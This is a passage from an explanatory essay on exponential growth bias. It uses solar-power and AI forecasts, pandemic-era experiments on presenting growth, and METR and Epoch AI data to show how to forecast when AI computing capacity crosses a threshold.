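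It is also hard to detect exponential growth bias from a test score, because a score can't go above 100% and so can't grow exponentially for long. An expert who said 14% may have expected models to improve slowly, or thought that hard problems require a kind of insight that models lacked, and neither is an error about compounding.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of AI progress in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In 2026 the group estimated that real progress had been about 65% to 75% as fast as the scenario assumed, so a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months. The forecasters had built exponential and faster-than-exponential growth into their models, so they can hardly have overlooked it.

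The two results are compatible because AI can progress faster than most experts expect but more slowly than in a particularly bold scenario. Whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate progress therefore depends partly on whose forecasts one checks.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the community's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028. To meet the definition, a single system has to pass several tests, including a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person and a test on the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Somebody has to give one system all of these tests, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The date could therefore move later even if AI models improve as fast as the forecasters expected. But the change could equally mean that the earlier forecasts were too optimistic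 about the models.

### Kurzweil's own predictions

Kurzweil's predictions about products and daily life can be checked, so they test his method better than his broad claims about progress do. He finished *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1998, and in 2010 he graded 147 of its predictions for 2009, rating 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute later asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half true or mostly true. A second group rated more than half of its predictions for 2019 plainly false.

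Much of the gap between 86% and less than half comes from wording. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. A generous grader may give credit because speech recognition worked fairly well in 2009, but most people still typed.

*The Singularity Is Near* describes Kurzweil correcting another forecaster for thinking linearly. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that scientists had already achieved this in mice, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. No such drug was available by 2013. The weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly by making people less hungry, so they don't fit either prediction, though Watson's runs until 2053.

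Laboratory progress may well have been exponential after 2003, but a drug also has to be safe and effective in people, and trials take years however fast computers become. His forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2023 also failed on his original estimate, even though computing power per dollar has a long record of exponential growth. So he was too early about computing hardware as well as about things that depend on more than hardware.

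He did warn against excessive optimism. In the same book, he wrote that investors in the railways of the 1830s and in the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 had noticed exponential growth and then expected far too much of it. He argued that internet use kept growing smoothly through the boom and the crash, and that only share prices outpaced it.

### Modis and the straight line on the chart

Kurzweil supported his claim that progress accelerates with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. To show that the line didn't depend on his own choice of events, he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American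 Museum of Natural History. He also used a version by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events from these lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

Modis disagreed with how Kurzweil used these milestones. In his 2006 review *The Singularity Myth*, he argued that natural growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. He had fitted such a curve to his own milestones, and it showed the pace of change peaking around the end of the twentieth century and then slowing. The same events therefore fit both a pace of change that is about to explode and one that has already peaked.

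Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he argues that a new method then takes over and overall growth continues, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Integrated circuits were the fifth such method in computing. The disagreement is about whether a successor will always arrive in time. Computing's four replacements in a century are encouraging but don't guarantee a fifth, and some technologies, such as Concorde, have not been replaced.

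Another weakness of the chart is that people remember and record recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose an author lists one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on. Each gap is then 90% of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points lie exactly on a straight line, whatever happened in history. An author with the same habit writing in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the pace of change approaching infinity in that year. Combining fifteen lists averages out individual authors' preferences but not a habit they all share.

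### Where the errors come from

The IEA's projections look like a clear example of linear thinking. Unearthed complained that the agency had projected roughly constant annual additions of capacity for fifteen years in a row. Constant additions make total capacity grow in a straight line, which is similar to what someone who ignored compounding would project.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, though. Way and colleagues found that the energy supplied by solar panels had grown by an average of 44% a year over three decades. At that rate, a quantity multiplies by 6.2 in five years. A person who instead adds 44% of the starting amount each year gets 3.2 times the original, about half the correct value. The IEA's 2010 projection for 2015 was a tenth of the correct value or less. Neglected compounding could account for a factor of about two, and the rest of the error must have another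 cause.

Compounding explains the 2024 forecast even less well, because that forecast covered only one year and was still about a third too low. Canary Media reports that installations up to that point in 2024 were 29% higher than a year before. If that rate held for the whole year, the world added about 460 gigawatts in 2023, so the agency's forecast of about 390 was below the previous year's total. Even someone who expected linear growth would have predicted an increase. The two organisations may count capacity differently, which could explain part of the difference.

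There is stronger evidence for model choice as an explanation. A computer can compound without error and still give a low forecast if the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. Many of the economists' models that Way and colleagues examined set a "floor cost" below which solar power could never fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. The models also capped how fast solar could grow. The IEA assumed that builders of every kind of power station pay 7% to 8% a year for their capital. Evans notes that the real figure for offshore wind in Europe was closer to 4%, enough to cut the cost of electricity from about $140 per megawatt-hour to $100. When the agency revised its financing assumptions in 2020, its outlook for renewables rose significantly, according to Carbon Brief.

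Exponential growth bias may have influenced the choice of those caps and floors. An economist with this bias might add a cap because the uncapped result looked absurd. The published models don't include the reasons for these choices.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts from experts and simple statistical models against the costs of energy technologies in 2019. The models came closer, which suggests that experts' judgment adds some pessimism. But the models were too pessimistic as well. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary by CORDIS, the European Union's research service, reports that the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Statistical models have no intuitions about growth, so their error probably arose because new policies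 and growing markets made costs fall faster than they had in the data.

Experts sometimes overestimate progress too. Gambhir (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, finds that forecasters in the 2010s underestimated the fall in the cost of offshore wind but overestimated it for nuclear power. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past forecasts show experts are often seriously overconfident, meaning that the true value too often falls outside the range they give. Overconfidence produces surprises in both directions, whereas exponential growth bias should make forecasts of growth too low.

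The IEA got total energy demand largely right in its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, according to three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who described their study in pv magazine. Its analysts could still underestimate exponential growth, because demand grows by only about 2% a year. Over twenty years that is a rise of 49% with compounding and 40% without, so an analyst who ignored compounding completely would be only 6% too low.

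Caution and incentives are harder to measure. An official agency may embarrass the governments that fund it if it predicts a boom in solar power that doesn't come, while a writer attracts more readers by predicting a bold date than a vague one. If such pressures matter, forecasters should give different answers when they are anonymous or earn money for accuracy. Comparing their private and published forecasts would test this directly.

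To check whether forecasters neglect compounding, a researcher could ask each one separately for a growth rate and a final amount. Someone who expects solar capacity to grow by 26% a year for ten years should expect about ten times as much at the end. If they say 3.6 times, they have added the percentages instead of compounding them. A forecaster who expects average growth of 10% a year and a final capacity of 2.6 times today's level has done the arithmetic correctly, and their forecast is lower because they expect solar power to grow more slowly.

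Modellers could also rerun an old scenario with the policies that governments later adopted. If the IEA's 2010 model then produced about 50 gigawatts for 2015, the agency's defence would be largely correct, but if it still produced 10, the model's other assumptions would be at fault. For AI, forecasters could specify the exact problems and testing rules in advance, which would remove the doubt about LiveCodeBench Pro.

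A study of whether experts underestimate growing technologies should choose its cases before anyone knows how they turned out. People write about forecasts of solar power because the errors were so large. A collection of famous surprises will contain many technologies that beat expectations and few for which experts correctly predicted modest progress.

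## Ways of presenting growth that reduce the error

If cases of a disease grow by 26% a day, they double every three days. A newspaper could report either figure, but its readers will probably make much larger errors in predicting cases if it reports the daily percentage. Researchers have compared these two formats and tested several other ways of presenting growth, along with short lessons and calculators, often during the Covid-19 pandemic. These remedies can only correct mistakes about compounding, and don't help anyone judge whether growth will continue.

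### Doubling times in place of growth rates

The students in Zurich who underestimated growth of 26% a day were one group in a larger experiment. Schonger and Sele put the same questions to 111 other students but gave them doubling times, three days for the fast epidemic and eight days for the slow one. Both groups started from 974 cases and estimated the number after 30 days:

| Epidemic | Correct answer | Median, growth rate | Median, doubling time | Too low, growth rate | Too low, doubling time |
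|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Slow | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |

A doubling time probably helps because people can double a number in their heads. Thirty days contain ten periods of three days, so a student could round 974 up to 1,000 and double it ten times, whereas hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. The median estimate of 256,000 is 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students may have used this method and lost count. Even when given a doubling time, two thirds of the students guessed too low for the fast epidemic, and the median was a quarter of the correct number.

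Schonger and Sele suggest that people who see a growth rate convert it with the rule of 72, which means dividing 72 by the percentage. At 9% a day this gives eight days, which is right, and at 26% it gives 2.8 days instead of three. The rule gets worse as growth gets faster. The computing power of AI chips has been growing by about 150% a year, for which the rule gives a doubling time of less than six months. The exact formula is

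doubling time = log 2 / log(1 + r)

where r is the growth per period, here 1.5 per year, and it gives about nine months. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a forecaster who used the rule of 72 would put the species threshold more than two years too early.

### Asking when instead of how much

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes two more groups of students in the experiment, who estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. One group was given a growth rate and the other a doubling time. For the fast epidemic, the median estimate in both groups was the correct answer, 30 days, but 42% of the students given a growth rate thought it would take longer, compared with 21% of those given a doubling time. For the slow epidemic, the correct answer is 80 days. The median estimate was 90 days with a growth rate, and 54% of the students thought it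 would take longer than it does. With a doubling time, the median was 80 days and 28% thought so.

Questions about time suit people who think linearly, because the number of doublings rises linearly with time. Ten doublings of eight days each take 80 days. Errors also look smaller in days, because a factor of eight in the number of cases is only three doublings, or nine days in the fast epidemic. But the result isn't just an effect of the scale, since the share of students who erred on the slow side would be the same on any scale.

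That share has its own weakness, because it counts a student who guessed five days as free of bias. People might also guess thirty days without calculating anything, because it is a month. The median of 80 days for the slow epidemic is harder to explain by luck.

People asked when computing power will reach the species threshold are estimating a date, so they may make smaller errors than people asked how many chips there will be in 2032. Their answers can still be wrong if they use a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power or a wrong doubling time.

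### What slower growth would achieve

Governments usually choose between faster and slower growth, so Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections a country would avoid in 30 days if measures such as hand-washing and social distancing cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. When the question used growth rates, the median answer was 8,600 and 94% of the students answered too low. With doubling times, the median was 82,000 and 87% answered too low.

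Some of this error follows from the first one. A student who expects only 15,000 cases can't believe that the measures would prevent nearly a million. But many answers were too low even by the students' own forecasts. Someone who expects 15,000 cases without the measures and 5,000 with them ought to answer 10,000. Among students who saw the question about measures first, a fitted line put the typical answer at 37% of the difference between their two forecasts when they were given growth rates, and at only 14% when they were given doubling times. The calculation leaves out students whose answer exceeded their forecast for the fast epidemic, which lowers these percentages somewhat.

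Students who made the two forecasts before seeing the question about measures did much better, at 69% and 81%. Schonger and Sele assigned the order at random, so making both forecasts first probably helps. The effect of a slowdown can be found by writing down the results with and without it, then subtracting.

Asking about time helped here too. The measures would delay the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days among students given growth rates and 50 among those given doubling times. The original report concludes that combining doubling times with questions about time "fully eliminates" the bias, which is true of the median student, although 36% of the students given that combination still underestimated the delay.

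The same mistake is easy to make about computing. Suppose a shortage of electricity lengthens the doubling time of the world's AI chips from nine months to eighteen. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the total would reach about 400 million by mid-2032 instead of 8.2 billion. That is about a twentieth as many chips, though a reader might expect half as many because the pace of growth has halved. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the slowdown would move the species threshold from mid-2032 to about the start of 2039.

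### Logarithmic graphs

On a logarithmic scale exponential growth becomes a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. They are less good at reading the scale. Gerda Ana Melnik-Leroy and her colleagues at Vilnius University tested both in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, with 47 students of foreign languages and 48 of computer science. Everyone saw the same invented Covid-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, some on an ordinary scale and some on a logarithmic one. These are the shares of correct answers:

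| Task | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of new cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which of two countries a third will resemble | 60% | 96% |

In a typical error, many students read a point halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000 as 500, as they would on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, this point stands for about 300. In the second task, 52% of those with the logarithmic graph thought that equal distances on the page meant equal numbers of cases.

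In the last task, the Czech outbreak had started later than Spain's but was growing in the same way. The two lines had similar slopes on the logarithmic graph, whereas on the ordinary graph the Czech curve was still low and looked more like Finland's. The students also estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10. Their estimates were too low on average with the ordinary scale and too high with the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic graph was better for recognising growth but didn't lead to accurate estimates.

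Melnik-Leroy and her colleagues then showed the students two slides. Students with the logarithmic graph learned that each labelled line stood for ten times as much as the one below, and those with the ordinary graph learned to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. Correct readings of the day's cases on the logarithmic graph rose from 35% to 89% among the computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among the language students. On the ordinary graph, correct answers about which country the Czech Republic would resemble rose from 61% to 93%.

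It isn't clear how much of this was due to the explanation, because the students were answering the same questions about the same data a second time, and the new graphs also had extra labels and grid lines. No group saw the new graphs without the explanation. A publisher could add the labels anyway, since doing so costs nothing.

Other experiments from the pandemic gave conflicting results about logarithmic graphs. Hutzler and colleagues asked volunteers to extend the curves of imaginary epidemics. Estimates were more accurate with a logarithmic axis, and changing the top of that axis no longer affected them. According to a literature review by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, Romano and colleagues found in 2020 that people had more trouble both describing logarithmic graphs and predicting from them. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think the results conflict because some studies tested reading and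 others tested prediction. That explains part of the conflict, but not why Romano's participants also did worse at prediction.

### Numbers instead of graphs

Newspapers could also print the figures without a graph. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, tested this in March 2020 with 334 online workers from 43 countries. Participants saw real case counts for three successive weeks in an unnamed country, either as numbers or as a graph, and predicted the counts for the next two weeks. They earned a bonus if they answered within a minute and came within 5% of the actual counts.

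The researchers measured bias on a logarithmic scale, as the share of the real growth that a prediction missed. A correct prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no further growth scores 1. The typical bias was about 0.48 with a graph and 0.37 with numbers. If cases really grew eightfold, someone with the typical bias would predict growth by a factor of three from a graph and 3.7 from numbers.

This is a modest gain, and it agrees with Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding that graphs made underestimation worse. With numbers, people can see that each count is several times the one before, and they don't have to read values off an axis. The time saved may have mattered because participants had only a minute to earn the bonus. Banerjee and colleagues recommend printing the numbers beside the usual graphs. They compared only these two formats, so the experiment can't show whether numbers would also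 beat a well-labelled logarithmic graph.

### Forecasting one step at a time

A long forecast becomes easier if people divide it into short ones. In one study in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast told all the participants how many cases the United States had and that the number was doubling every three days. Some participants estimated the number after 15 days directly. The others first estimated it for four earlier dates, each three days apart, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high on average.

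Each step covered exactly one doubling, so the participants only had to double the number they had just written. Weekly steps would have been harder, and the method may work less well when the forecaster doesn't know the doubling time.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment with 124 German students. The students learned that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number on 9 April. Estimates in the group that worked in steps were 142% higher on average. They also reanalysed the American data and concluded that 10 to 15% of the respondents had probably either clicked at random or not read the questions properly. Such answers raised the American averages, so the German figures are less distorted.

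The German experiment has a different problem. Only the group that worked in steps was told that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, while the others had to work this out from the two counts. The hint may therefore explain much of the effect. In the American study both groups knew the doubling time, so it is the better test of the steps themselves. Its participants were less careful, but the studies have different weaknesses and both found a large effect.

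Better compounding didn't make these forecasts accurate. Five doublings from 50,000 give 1.6 million cases by 9 April, but the epidemic had slowed, and the United States had confirmed far fewer by then. The steps showed people what constant doubling would produce, but people still had to judge whether to expect it.

Lammers and his colleagues also tested a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days. People who read it gave better estimates of recent case numbers, but they still underestimated the growth. The comparison group was told neither of these things, so the improvement may have come from knowing the doubling time rather than from awareness of the bias, which hadn't protected the students in Zurich.

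### Calculators and formulas

A calculator removes the need to compound in one's head. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested how much this helps with 76 business students at a German university, who had studied compound interest in their first year. The students answered 14 questions about savings and investments, first without a calculator and then with one, and earned more for accurate answers. The share of answers within 10% of the correct value rose from 8% to 75%, but the gain depended on the type of question:

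| What the question involved | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 11% | 89% |
| The difference between two growing sums | 5% | 87% |
| Two rates combined, such as returns and fees | 8% | 78% |
| A series of yearly payments into a savings plan | 2% | 10% |

In a savings plan, each payment earns interest for a different length of time, so the student has to work out what to add up before a calculator can help. Cordes and colleagues call this a conceptual problem rather than an arithmetical one. Forecasting the world's stock of AI chips poses the same problem, because the forecaster has to work out the right amounts before adding up many years' sales.

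The students didn't know when the calculator would help. They were willing to pay about €8.65 for it on the savings-plan questions, although it raised their earnings there by only €1.62. When they had the calculator, they estimated on average a 59% chance that such an answer was nearly right, but only 10% of the answers were.

Knowing the right formula may reduce the error more than a calculator alone. *In Equations We Trust?* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) found that people who could use the formula for compound savings also made less biased estimates of both savings and debts without a calculator. The formula may have given them a feel for growth, or they may have already been better with numbers. Some of them also wrongly applied a version of the savings formula to loans and gave answers well above the sum originally borrowed.

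A more recent experiment, reported in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World* (Foltice, 2025), tried to teach the formula. It asked 354 American adults how much $30,000 in savings would grow to, and how much a $30,000 car would cost after years of inflation. With a calculator, they got only 37.5% of the savings questions and 29.5% of the inflation questions right. At 10% a year for 30 years, both answers should be about $523,000. The median answer was $300,000 for the savings and $150,000 for the car. Adding 10% of the original sum every year would give $120,000, so many people apparently didn't see that price rises compound.

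The participants then took a lesson of five to ten minutes. About half learned the formula, and the others used a spreadsheet with interactive charts. Both lessons greatly reduced the bias, with no significant difference between them, and people who had been unable to do the calculation improved most. But Foltice had no group that went without a lesson and retested everyone on the same rates and 30-year period, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The retest also took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last a month.

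### One computing forecast in nine forms

Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, keeps doubling every nine months. A writer could present this assumption in any of these ways:

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Monthly growth rate | The stock grows by 8% a month. |
| Yearly growth rate | The stock grows by 152% a year. |
| Doubling time | The stock doubles every nine months. |
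| Numbers at year's end | 20 million in 2025, 50 million in 2026, 127 million in 2027, 320 million in 2028 |
| One doubling at a time | 40 million in September 2026, 80 million in June 2027, 160 million in March 2028, 320 million in December 2028 |
| Time to a threshold | The stock will reach 8.2 billion, or one unit per living person, in mid-2032. |
| Formula | 20 million × 2^(years / 0.75) |
| Ordinary graph up to 8.2 billion | A curve that has climbed only 4% of the graph's height by the end of 2028 |
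| Logarithmic graph | A straight line that rises tenfold every two and a half years |

A reader who adds percentages instead of compounding them would expect about 78 million at the end of 2028 from the monthly rate and 111 million from the yearly one. A reader who is given the doubling time but adds 20 million every nine months would expect 100 million. A doubling time therefore reduces the error only when it prompts people to double the latest number.

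With the lists of numbers, readers don't have to compound anything before 2029, but the lists hide the assumption of a constant doubling time. A writer can spare readers the compounding and still show the assumption by giving the doubling time, a few totals and the date of the threshold together. Any accompanying logarithmic graph should have labels between the powers of ten.

### Whether the remedies would help professional forecasters

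These experiments tested students, online workers and other members of the public, mostly without calculators. The jump from 15,000 to 256,000 in Schonger and Sele's experiment is therefore weak evidence about forecasts that professionals calculate on spreadsheets. It is more relevant when an expert answers a survey quickly or judges a result by intuition.

Mistakes that people make even with a calculator are more likely to affect professionals. The business students had the right training and still failed at savings plans, and the computer science students misread the logarithmic scale at least as often as the language students did. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite two studies of people with more expertise. Christandl and Fetchenhauer found in 2009 that expertise made little or no difference to the bias, and Menge and colleagues found in 2018 that even professional ecologists interpreted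 graphs more accurately on ordinary scales.

Watching exponential growth doesn't seem to be enough to correct the error either. In Banerjee's experiment, participants from countries with at least 1,000 coronavirus cases had a typical bias of 0.57, compared with 0.35 for those from countries with fewer than 100. The first group may have had more reason to expect the epidemic to slow, though. Training may still make people quicker to learn, since the computer science students gained more from the two slides than the language students, though both groups started with similar errors.

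Foltice's experiment, the most recent of these, again tested ordinary adults on household finance. A survey of AI experts could test the remedies on professionals at little cost. The organisers could ask a random half of the panel how large the stock of AI chips will be at the end of 2030 and the other half when it will reach a given size, then convert every answer into an average growth rate. If the first half's answers implied much slower growth than the second's, the wording of the question would be affecting the experts' forecasts too.

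## Forecasting a growing quantity and the date it crosses a threshold

A forecaster can calculate compound growth correctly and still get the date wrong by many years, because the calculation depends on a growth rate and the same data often support several. The rate may also change, or growth may stop before the quantity reaches the threshold. A useful forecast allows for these possibilities and gives a probability for each date.

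### Fitting a rate

Forecasters usually take the logarithm of every data point and fit a straight line:

log2 N(t) = a + b × t

If t is in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time. The best-fitting line minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Taking logarithms first makes a 10% error count the same whether the value is small or large. Otherwise, the latest and largest values would almost completely determine the fit.

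The result depends on which years the forecaster includes. METR (2026) fits lines like this to "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest in METR's table of January 2026 was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Here is where each of METR's three fits leads from there:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon one year later |
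|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The same measurements therefore support either a forecast of half a working week or one of more than two weeks. Part of the difference comes from a pause in 2023, when GPT-4's March version had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and its November version 3.6. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out those eight or so months of almost no progress, so it shows faster growth than a line that starts in 2023, as any trend does when it starts just after a pause instead of just before it.

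A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 57 hours after a year. That range is narrower than the one in the table because it is calculated for a single starting year. METR gives no interval for the fastest rate.

The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and removed some faulty ones. Although the models had not changed, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, its two GPT-4 estimates fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

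New data can show whether a fit still holds. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with observations up to April 2026, gives METR's later doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January figures, so the data from newer models didn't show which doubling time to use.

A long window provides more data, but a short one is more relevant if something has permanently changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, illustrates the risk of the long window. According to the essay, the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for software engineering, the writer found them much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x year* illustrates the risk of the short window. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once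 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. A forecaster who can't decide between these views should do the calculation with more than one rate.

### When the rate changes

Epoch AI's figures for AI chips show how a single trend line can hide a slowdown. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. In October, it reported that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

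Both figures describe quarterly sales, although the January page introduces its result as growth in "total available computing capacity". The two figures differ mainly in the years they cover. The January figure averages the boom of 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT, with the slower growth that followed. The October figure starts after the boom and includes more recent sales.

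The slowdown was already visible in January. Nvidia and Google, the only companies that Epoch AI's table covers before 2024, together sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022, 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and 1.5 million in the last quarter of 2024. Sales therefore grew 5.9-fold in the first year and 2.9-fold in the second, and neither matches the 3.3-fold figure.

Another weakness of the January line is that AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the table only in the first quarter of 2024, so part of the increase at that point comes from counting more companies. This makes the line too steep, because by the table's figures the three companies supplied 25% of that quarter's computing power. Epoch AI thought the effect was probably minimal, because the three made less than 10% of all chips at the time.

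The correction changes the estimated date of the species threshold. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the computing power of the world's AI chips must double 8.7 more times after the end of 2025 to reach it. That takes until early 2031 if each doubling takes seven months and until mid-2032 if each takes nine, a difference of almost a year and a half.

It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. The largest site planned for the start of 2028 would have 3.7 million. If companies build what they have announced and nothing bigger, the record will double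 about every eight and a half months until then, rather than every seven. But construction could be delayed, and companies could announce larger sites.

Growth is slower still when measured over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling roughly every ten months. The seven-month doubling time came from an unusual period, which matters for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s.

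### Ceilings

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. The simplest model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve. If E(t) is the amount that exponential growth would give and C is the ceiling, then

N(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/C)

While E is tiny compared with C, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. The logistic curve is lower than the exponential by the fraction N/C, so it is 1% lower when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and half as high at 50%.

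The next table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an initial doubling time of nine months. The figures are in millions.

| End of | No ceiling | Ceiling of 20 billion | Ceiling of 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| 2028 | 320 | 315 | 276 |
| 2030 | 2,030 | 1,840 | 1,010 |
| 2032 | 12,900 | 7,840 | 1,730 |
| 2034 | 81,900 | 16,100 | 1,950 |

The lower ceiling keeps the stock below 8.2 billion permanently, but it changes the projected stock at the end of 2026 by only about 2%, much less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates. Even a stock of 276 million at the end of 2028 would not prove that a ceiling exists, because exponential growth with a doubling time of nine and a half months gives the same number. A good fit to the early data is therefore no evidence that growth will continue to the threshold.

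A ceiling well above the threshold T hardly affects the date. The delay is

delay = d × log2(1 / (1 − T/C))

where d is the doubling time. A ceiling twice as high as the threshold costs exactly one doubling time, and a ceiling ten times as high costs about 15% of one. The forecaster mostly needs to know whether the ceiling is above the threshold or below it, and has to look for the answer in what growth consumes.

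Electricity is one such resource. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, Stanford University's AI Index estimated that AI data centres with the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s used 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment used the rest. The total comes to about 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent. At this rate, 8.2 billion of them would need about 14,000 gigawatts, four times as much as the world generates.

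Chips are becoming more efficient. By the ratings in Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 draws about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, and the B200, which went on sale in late 2024, draws 475. If AI could use a tenth of the electricity the world generates today, reaching 8.2 billion would require a 40-fold improvement in efficiency over the 2025 average. At the pace from the A100 to the B200, that would take about 17 years. New power stations, better cooling or a lower estimate for the brain would shorten that time. But reaching 8.2 billion by 2032, as a constant doubling time implies, would require much faster progress than Nvidia has made so far.

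Money looks at least as restrictive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product according to Epoch AI. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, the amount of computing sold can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending grows 1.9-fold. At that rate, annual spending would reach about $50 trillion in 2032, nearly half of what the world now produces. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, less than the 90% required. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would need other sources of money to sustain even 70% growth.

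Some constraints slow growth without setting a ceiling. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one module) limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Manufacturers can remove that bottleneck by building more factories, but spending has a ceiling because the world can't spend more than it produces.

Forecasters can also set a ceiling too low, as some energy modellers did for the growth of solar power. And AI might raise economic output enough to pay for far more computing. Assigning a probability to each of several possible ceilings is safer than choosing one.

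### How errors grow with the horizon

Even without a ceiling, growth is irregular. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond wanted to know how far a forecast of technological progress is likely to be off. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

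The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. The shock is random and differs from year to year.

A forecaster who uses an ordinary trend line assumes that shocks are temporary. If costs are 20% above the line this year, the forecaster expects them to return to it. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts from this year's cost and draws a line parallel to the old one. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk method gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

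It also gives a formula for the expected error. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past changes used to estimate the drift, and τ (tau) the number of years ahead, then

average squared error = s² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. They partly cancel, so on their own they would make the error grow only with the square root of time. The term τ²/m comes from misestimating the drift, which adds the same error every year. This second term is larger once the forecast period is longer than the period the data cover.

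Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data, with s about 0.24. These are the factors by which a typical forecast would be wrong:

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 37 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 3.9 |

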